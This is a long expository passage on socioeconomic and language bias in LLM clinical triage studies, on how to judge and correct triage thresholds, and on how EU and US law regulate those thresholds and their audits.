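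Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 352 records of children's emergency visits. When they added that a child had visited several times recently, the model lowered the urgency of 19% of cases and raised it in 6%. When they added that there had been no recent visits, it lowered the urgency of 20% and raised it in 3%. Neither study tried a plainly neutral sentence, such as one giving the colour of the patient's coat, so almost any extra sentence might have had this effect.

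Some of Zhang's sentences also contain medical information. The uninsured patient "reports delaying care due to cost concerns", and a nurse could reasonably worry more about someone who has waited. Zhang's finding about ambulances is a clearer problem. The model rated patients who came by ambulance as more urgent, and in the hospital's records White patients came by ambulance more often than Black patients with the same ESI level. A model could therefore favour White patients without using race.

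### Housing, insurance, income and location

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income ones. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they also directed patients labelled as homeless to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment more often. Homelessness might be a reason to see someone sooner, but it is hard to think of a medical reason for scanning high-income patients more often.

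Aljohani and colleagues give figures for each direction. Their prompt told the models to ignore housing, insurance and neighbourhood income, among other things. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B still changed its answer, both before and after the researchers trained it further on triage cases.

| Added detail | Original: less urgent | Original: more urgent | Retrained: less urgent | Retrained: more urgent |
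|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The original model changed its answer about equally often for stable and unstable housing, but in opposite directions, so a count of changes alone would have hidden the difference. Larger models were no more consistent. When the researchers added a detail about living conditions, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 57% of cases and Google's medical model, MedGemma-27B-IT, in 41%.

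Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested three newer, cheaper commercial models of the kind companies are likely to use for triage. The patient always had two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room in 23% of answers when the patient mentioned living in one of the city's nicer postcodes, and in 73% when the patient was uninsured. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 63% of answers when the patient had private insurance, and in 100% when the patient had none. Each percentage is based on 30 answers.

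Wong concludes that all three models sent poorer patients to the emergency room more often, but the results for GPT-5.4-mini don't support this. It sent a patient with two jobs and no insurance there least often, at 87%, and a patient who simply had no insurance most often, at 100%.

Wong also tested the models with a ZIP code as the only clue to a patient's circumstances. Gemini recommended the emergency room in 75% of answers for low-income ZIP codes and 64% for high-income ones, and the low-income rate was higher in all six pairs of areas. Its explanations never mentioned the ZIP code, income or access to care. Claude and GPT showed no reliable gap, which Wong takes as a real difference between models. But the reported gaps and significance levels imply that both gave nearly every patient the same advice, presumably to go to the emergency room, which left almost no room for a gap to appear.

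Unlike some other tests, Ramaswamy and colleagues' study found no clear effect when they added a barrier to getting care to some of their ChatGPT Health cases. Where doctors considered two neighbouring levels acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 9.6% of cases with a barrier and 7.1% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A remark designed to anchor the system's judgement raised the rate much more, from 3.3% to 13.3%.

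### When the answer should move

A model that gave the same answer whatever the patient's circumstances would also be unsafe. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (2024) reports that models diagnosed such diseases better when given the patient's location and risk factors as well as the symptoms. Watery diarrhoea, for example, is more likely to be caused by cholera in a town with a cholera outbreak. Homelessness can also raise medical risk, for instance when someone can't keep a wound clean.

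Suppose two fifty-year-old men have had a red, swollen leg for three days, with a mild fever and normal blood pressure. A model tells the one who rents a flat to see a doctor this week and the one who sleeps outdoors to go to the emergency department. The following evidence would help determine whether the difference is justified.

| Evidence | If justified by medical risk | If the label alone is responsible |
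|---|---|---|
| Similar past patients who developed a dangerous infection | 12% of homeless, 6% of housed | 6% of both |
| Add that the second man now has a clean room and daily visits from a nurse | The gap shrinks or closes | The gap remains |
| Give both men a sprained finger instead | No gap | The gap remains |

With a single risk threshold of 10%, the figures in the first row would justify different advice. The comparison needs outcomes such as blood poisoning, surgery or death. Hospital admissions would be misleading, since doctors may admit a homeless man only because he has nowhere to recover. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports one such test, which judged changes in priority by patients' outcomes and found harmful changes from homelessness but not from insurance.

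Patients at equal risk may still warrant different thresholds, because the harms may differ. If the homeless man can't get a clinic appointment, a referral may do him twice as much good. B is then 18 times C instead of nine times, his threshold falls to 1/19, or about 5%, and a 6% risk is enough to refer him. That would be a reason to send him to the emergency department, but not to record his leg as more dangerous. That reason would disappear if the hospital could book him into a clinic the next morning.

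Gemini's answers fit this second reason better than the first. It rated the severity of the headache case at about 8 out of 10 regardless of the patient's insurance or housing, and changed only its advice. Wong accepts that access can matter, since American emergency departments must treat people who can't pay and an uninsured patient may never get a specialist appointment. But a ZIP code doesn't show whether a particular patient can get one, and the patient can't correct the model's assumption if the model never mentions it.

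Wong mainly objects that these symptoms may mean dangerous pressure inside the skull, so everyone who has them needs urgent assessment. On that view, the error is telling well-off patients to wait. But *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) describes essentially the same symptoms as clinically ambiguous, with causes ranging from a tension headache to raised pressure. If they are ambiguous, poor access to care could reasonably decide whether a patient is told to seek urgent assessment. Neither study asked doctors for the right answer, so it remains unclear whether the model was too cautious with poor patients or not cautious enough with rich ones.

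The second of these studies varied the language of the prompt. Gemini recommended the emergency room in 30% of answers in English and none in Japanese or Hindi, though its severity ratings again barely changed. When the English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the rate fell to 7%. Wong infers that the model uses the prompt's language as a proxy for the patient's country and follows that country's medical customs. Advice to visit a clinic first may suit a patient in Tokyo, but it could endanger a Hindi speaker in San Francisco.

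Wong's remedy is to state the patient's location. But even with every patient placed in the United States, the rate ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese, which suggests that language mattered as more than a clue to location.

### Whether instructions or a fixed protocol help

Wong also told the models to assess urgency independently of occupation, insurance and address. The gap between the highest and lowest rates fell from 50 to 17 percentage points for Gemini and from 37 to zero for Claude. Gemini's ZIP-code gap fell from 11.4 to 5.8 points, although it widened in one of the six pairs. But in the same instruction, Wong told the models to judge by the worst plausible cause. That could close a gap merely by sending nearly everyone to the emergency room, so the two parts of the instruction need to be tested separately.

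In the other studies, putting the protocol in the prompt did not stop the models' answers from changing with the patient's circumstances. Zhang included the ESI definitions, as did Aljohani and colleagues, who also named the details to ignore.

Asking a model to reason step by step can make its triage worse. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in about 9,300 emergency cases. With step-by-step reasoning, four of five models changed their answers more often after the swap, and all five agreed less with the levels that nurses had assigned. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that such reasoning helped little when clinical notes contained stigmatising language, and that having the model first rewrite the notes in neutral terms helped even less.

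Removing the detail worked much better in one case. Without names, ages and genders, Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer in 0.5% of pairs instead of 11.7%, and its agreement with nurses fell only slightly. But age often matters medically, and homelessness can too. A hospital that deleted every mention of housing would lose information it may need to judge the risk to a patient who sleeps outdoors.

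The steadiest model in Aljohani and colleagues' test was a version of Qwen given further training. It changed its answer in 5% of cases when the researchers added a detail about living conditions, compared with 17% for the original. The retrained model still responded to other new information. When the researchers added that a child was having a seizure on arrival, it raised the urgency every time, while the original did so in 86% of cases. However, nurses had assigned the urgency levels in most of its training cases, so it may have learned any bias they had.

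Another approach is to have the model supply only a probability and let software apply the threshold, which software can do more reliably. Yamin and colleagues found that capable models generally adjust their decisions when the prompt states how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless visit, but Claude models adjusted less than instructed and some small models hardly adjusted at all. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) applies a separate threshold to model scores for medical images. For 11 of 13 chest X-ray findings, the best threshold was below the default of 50%, and no single threshold suited every task.

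In Wong's headache case, a fixed threshold on the severity rating would have given nearly every patient the same advice, because the ratings hardly varied. It would also have ignored differences in access to care. A hospital could account for these differences with a written exception, such as a lower threshold for patients who have nowhere to sleep. Staff could ask patients whether the exception applies instead of having the model infer it from an address.

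## Who sets a threshold and who checks it

A hospital that gives homeless patients a lower threshold for emergency care needs someone to choose that threshold and someone else to check its effects. European and American law regulates the software and the grounds for treating people differently, but rarely the choice of threshold.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. *Annex III* of the Act lists emergency patient triage systems among these, along with systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a system that ranks applications for income support when resources are short is high-risk, and so is one that flags applications for a fraud check, even if a caseworker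 then decides. Software that only identifies people who may need preventive care is not high-risk, as long as nobody uses its output to rank or exclude them.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't cover Auckland's hand-chosen points or New York's SOFA tiers. It would, however, cover a learned model with the same effect on patients.

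The developer of a high-risk system must examine its data for bias, take account of where people will use the system, and document the main design choices. The design must let a trained person understand the system's limits and override it, and the organisation using the system must appoint such a person. Human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, according to Mondaq's summary of the draft guidelines.

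The European Commission's *Article 27* text also requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the systems in Annex III. They must state which groups are likely to be affected, what harms those groups may suffer and what they will do if those harms occur. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that this duty is a minimum and that member states may demand more. If so, a state could make hospitals publish every threshold and the reason for it, which the Act itself doesn't require. Under the Act, a hospital could name homeless patients as an affected group without explaining why their threshold is 5% and not 8%.

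Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems that count as high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. This probably includes tuberculosis X-ray software and language models that assess symptoms. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. An agency that installs a benefits model in November 2027 may therefore have almost three years before the duties apply, unless it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether a new threshold counts as a significant change.

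One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but an applicant whom a benefits model wrongly refuses in 2028 might object to the delay instead.

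*Article 4a* of the amended AI Act also permits some use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The use must be strictly necessary, other data must be inadequate for the purpose, and nobody may pass the data on. Hospitals and agencies may run such checks on systems they use, but the article doesn't oblige them to. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, which makes it harder to repeat the check later.

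### European law on automated decisions

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can make such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, under a law with suitable safeguards, or where a contract requires it. If the organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

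Having an official sign the decision does not by itself exempt an organisation from the rules on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. A fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow could meet that description.

In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. It suggested that one way to provide this is to explain how different data would have changed the result. An agency that sets different thresholds for different areas could tell an applicant that she would have qualified at another address, which would also show her what to challenge.

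### American rules

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. A May 2024 rule from the health department applies this to "patient care decision support tools", whether automated or not, so it covers SOFA tiers on paper as well as software. From May 2025, hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The department said it may consider whether a hospital has customised a tool when judging those efforts, so a hospital that sets its own threshold should keep the evidence for it.

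A rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on paper but falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcement against disparate impact, and that December the Justice Department removed the ban on it from its regulations under Title VI, the civil-rights law that covers recipients of federal money. Individuals have been unable to sue under those regulations since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, so federal enforcement was the main remedy. The federal government is now much less likely to investigate a threshold based on house prices that happens to exclude many Black patients.

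In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on federal agencies' own AI systems. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as decisions about access to federal benefits. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, trained human oversight and a way to appeal for these systems, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum doesn't bind private hospitals, or state agencies that choose their own software.

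### Race and area deprivation in law

These rules treat an adjustment by race very differently from one by area deprivation.

| Law | Adjustment by race | Adjustment by area deprivation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Auditors need to meet the conditions for sensitive data | No special conditions for data on deprivation |
| GDPR | Sensitive data, usable only under narrow exceptions | Ordinary personal data |
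| EU equality law | Forbidden, except for measures that compensate for disadvantage | No equivalent directive |
| Section 1557 rule | Hospital must look for it and reduce the risk | No duty to look for it |
| US Constitution and Title VI | Very hard to justify | Usually lawful if it has a rational purpose |
| Federal high-impact AI | Impact assessment covers civil rights | No separate treatment |

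Area deprivation is therefore the safer legal choice on both sides of the Atlantic, but it can still be challenged, because a district can be a proxy for ethnicity. In 2015 the Court of Justice considered the case of a Bulgarian electricity company that had put its meters about six metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for customers to read. The court held that this could be ethnic discrimination, and that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could also complain of it. A lower threshold for fraud investigations in a mostly minority district could be found unlawful for the same reason.

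In the United States, the legal risk is greatest for adjustments that help minorities. Justice Department guidance from July 2025 warns organisations with federal funding against choosing areas mainly for their racial make-up. The Pittsburgh ventilator policy gave two reasons for adjusting patients' scores by a point for neighbourhood deprivation: unjust living conditions, and scores that overestimate Black patients' risk of death. The first reason is fairly safe under that guidance, but the second could become evidence that the hospital was using neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

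This gives hospitals an incentive to record their reasons vaguely. A hospital that honestly records a racial gap as its reason may strengthen the case against itself, whereas a vague reason is safer in court but makes the hospital much harder to audit. New Zealand's law on special measures creates the opposite incentive, because evidence of a group's disadvantage is what makes the adjustment lawful.

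### Choosing who decides

The law leaves several candidates for the job of setting a threshold.

| Candidate | What they know | Incentives | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the score behaves across sites and versions | Sales, and avoiding blame for missed cases | Customers and regulators |
| Clinician | The patient, and what a missed case does | The patient's welfare, and fear of a lawsuit | Patients, courts and professional bodies |
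| Agency | Capacity, costs and results across sites | Keeping to budget and avoiding scandal | Ministers, auditors and courts |
| Legislature | What voters will support, but little about scores | Re-election | Voters |
| Affected public | What a refusal or a needless trip costs | Their own needs, which conflict | Nobody, unless they elect representatives |

No candidate is good enough on all three counts to choose alone, but several can share the decision because a threshold combines several judgements. The formula C/(B + C) suggests how to divide them. The developer can report what the score means and how accurate it is. Clinicians and patients can estimate B, the value of finding a case, and C, the harm of a needless referral. A legislature, or a body that answers to one, should decide how much extra weight to give a benefit to a poor person, because no data can settle that. The agency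 can then combine these judgements with its capacity, set the threshold and put a named official in charge of it.

Legislatures are slow, which is a serious problem during an outbreak, but they can approve a rule in advance. The cholera definitions already specify when an outbreak begins and ends, so nobody has to debate the threshold while patients are arriving. Legislatures may also neglect minorities who have few votes, so courts and equality bodies need the power to review their decisions.

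Clinicians should be able to override a threshold but not set their own. If they set their own, a patient's chance of a bed would depend on who was on duty. A single doctor also sees too few cases to notice a pattern across districts.

The affected public is the hardest group to involve well. A panel needs both people who would gain from an adjustment and people who would lose their places, and it needs some power. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients advised the city to stop its fraud model, but the city carried on for more than a year. A right to delay a new threshold until the city had answered in writing would have given the council more influence without a veto.

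### An audit in five steps

An audit should be possible for someone who had no part in setting the threshold.

1. **Record the threshold.** The agency writes down the number, its reason, its owner and an expiry date. For the X-ray truck in Manila, the entry might give a threshold of 32, chosen because tests on people just below it rarely found tuberculosis, and an expiry date no later than the next software update. A threshold set for an outbreak should expire with the outbreak. Auckland kept no such record.
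2. **Check calibration by place.** The auditor compares predicted risk with what happened in each district. This should include some people chosen at random, in case the records miss illness.
3. **Compare people just above and just below the threshold.** If 10% of those just above it are cases in one district and 5% in another, the two districts face different risk standards. Telling those figures apart reliably takes about 430 people from each district. Services rarely test anyone below the threshold, so they need to test a random sample. For a cash benefit, the auditor can compare later hunger or debt on either side to see what the payment achieved. That fails if people have manipulated their scores to get under the threshold, as some did in Colombia.
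4. **Count who gains and who loses.** The auditor runs the list again without the adjustment and finds everyone whose decision changes. In the example of two districts with 250 places, tripling the weight on poor residents moves 50 places. The 50 people who gain them include 10 who are sick, and the 50 who lose them include 25. Interviews with a sample of those who gained would show how many are actually poor.
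5. **Review overrides.** Suppose doctors refer 40 of 200 refused patients in a rich district but only 8 of 200 in a poor one. The hospital may in practice have a lower threshold for the rich, and the patients' outcomes would show whether the doctors had good reason. If nobody ever overrides the system, staff may have stopped checking it.

Checking a risk score against patients' outcomes can mislead auditors, because treatment changes those outcomes. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) explains this problem. Suppose a score correctly gives 100 people in each of two districts an 8% risk of a serious illness, and treatment prevents three-quarters of cases. The threshold for treatment is 5% in the poor district and 10% in the rich one, so only the people in the poor district are treated. Two people then fall ill in the poor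 district and eight in the rich one. A simple check would conclude that the score was four times too high for the poor district, when the difference came from the lower threshold. If the hospital reduced the score there to 2%, people in that district would fall below the 5% threshold and lose the treatment that had prevented six cases.

Neher and Wolfson address this problem by estimating what would have happened without treatment. They combine a model of outcomes among untreated people with a model of who receives treatment, and the estimate is sound if either model is right. The method works only if some comparable people went untreated. If a hospital treats everyone above the threshold, the auditor may have to rely on data from before the system began.

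### Why average success rates mislead

Auditors often skip the third step and compare the share of cases among everyone referred. Comparing these averages can lead them to the opposite of the correct conclusion, as two new imaginary districts show.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 20% | 10% |
| Referred just above the threshold | 900 people, 180 cases | 200 people, 20 cases |
| Referred far above the threshold | 100 people, 50 cases | 300 people, 180 cases |
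| Success rate among everyone referred | 23% | 40% |
| Success rate just above the threshold | 20% | 10% |

The clinic is stricter with North, where someone with a 15% risk gets no referral. A reporter who saw only the averages might conclude the opposite, because referrals in South find a case more often. South's average is higher only because more of its residents are very likely to be ill. Raising North's threshold to equalise the averages would widen the gap between the two thresholds.

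### When better calibration widens the gap

Calibration and equal error rates can also conflict when a hospital repairs a score. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested this in *KAISEN* with 48 sets of 12,000 simulated patients, three sets for each of 16 diseases. They trained a model on each set to predict the disease, then measured the gap between insurance groups, defined as the largest difference in either sensitivity or false-positive rate.

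Recalibrating the score separately for each insurance group improved calibration in 33 of the 48 runs, but it widened the error-rate gap in 28 runs and narrowed it in 19. The average change in the gap was close to zero, so recalibration does not generally make the gap worse, but a hospital that recalibrates can't predict whether its gap will widen or narrow.

In the earlier example of a poor and a rich district, an auditor who looked only at the largest gap between the districts would have advised against correcting the poor district's scores, which were half the true risk. Before the correction, the largest gap was 8 percentage points, in sensitivity. Correcting the scores raised the largest gap to about 37 points, in the false-positive rate, but it also found 80 more sick people.

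Roy and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each insurance group to minimize the gap without losing much accuracy. This narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 points to 22. The consistency is useful to know, but the method was designed to reduce this gap. Separate thresholds also require staff to know each patient's group when they decide. Roy and colleagues accept that this would need legal and ethical oversight, and that their results do not show how large such gaps are among real patients.

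### Which groups auditors examine

An audit finds gaps only between the groups it compares. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI from 2020 to 2024.

| Kind of group | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| Demographic, such as sex, race or age | 90% |
| Socioeconomic, such as income or insurance | 19% |
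| Clinical, such as other illnesses | 14% |
| Institutional, such as type of scanner or hospital location | 5% |

Only five studies in the review compared people by income, and area deprivation is not among the variables it lists. The review searched one database for papers on "bias mitigation", so it may have missed some studies. Still, it suggests that researchers seldom check for differences by deprivation, which many context-dependent thresholds rely on. European law does not class deprivation as sensitive data, so it is not the main obstacle to these checks, although an auditor still needs a lawful basis for using patients' diagnoses.

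One way to find neglected groups is to ask people. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford's hospitals and identified eleven more groups at risk, most of them socioeconomic or clinical. Another way is to search the data. Neher and Wolfson's method repeatedly splits patients by whichever characteristic best separates accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and stops when no split is statistically convincing. It can find groups that nobody thought to check. For example, it might show that a score predicts poorly for elderly tenants in two districts.

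Small groups are a problem for either approach. Roy and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a five-point gap takes roughly 8,000 people per group, but half of their groups had about 300 or fewer in the test data. They found no statistically significant gap by age in any disease, but the average gap was 11 points and their test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 33 points.

An audit can also test for the wrong cause without anyone noticing. Roy and colleagues built a bias into the model through certain patient data, then ran their diagnostic test on unrelated data. The test reported no material disparity in 36 of 48 runs and attributed the disparity to faulty diagnoses in the other 12. The researchers recommend that auditors publish the smallest gap they could have detected and the proxies they tested. A hospital could then tell whether "no disparity found" came from a thorough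 search or a test on 30 patients.
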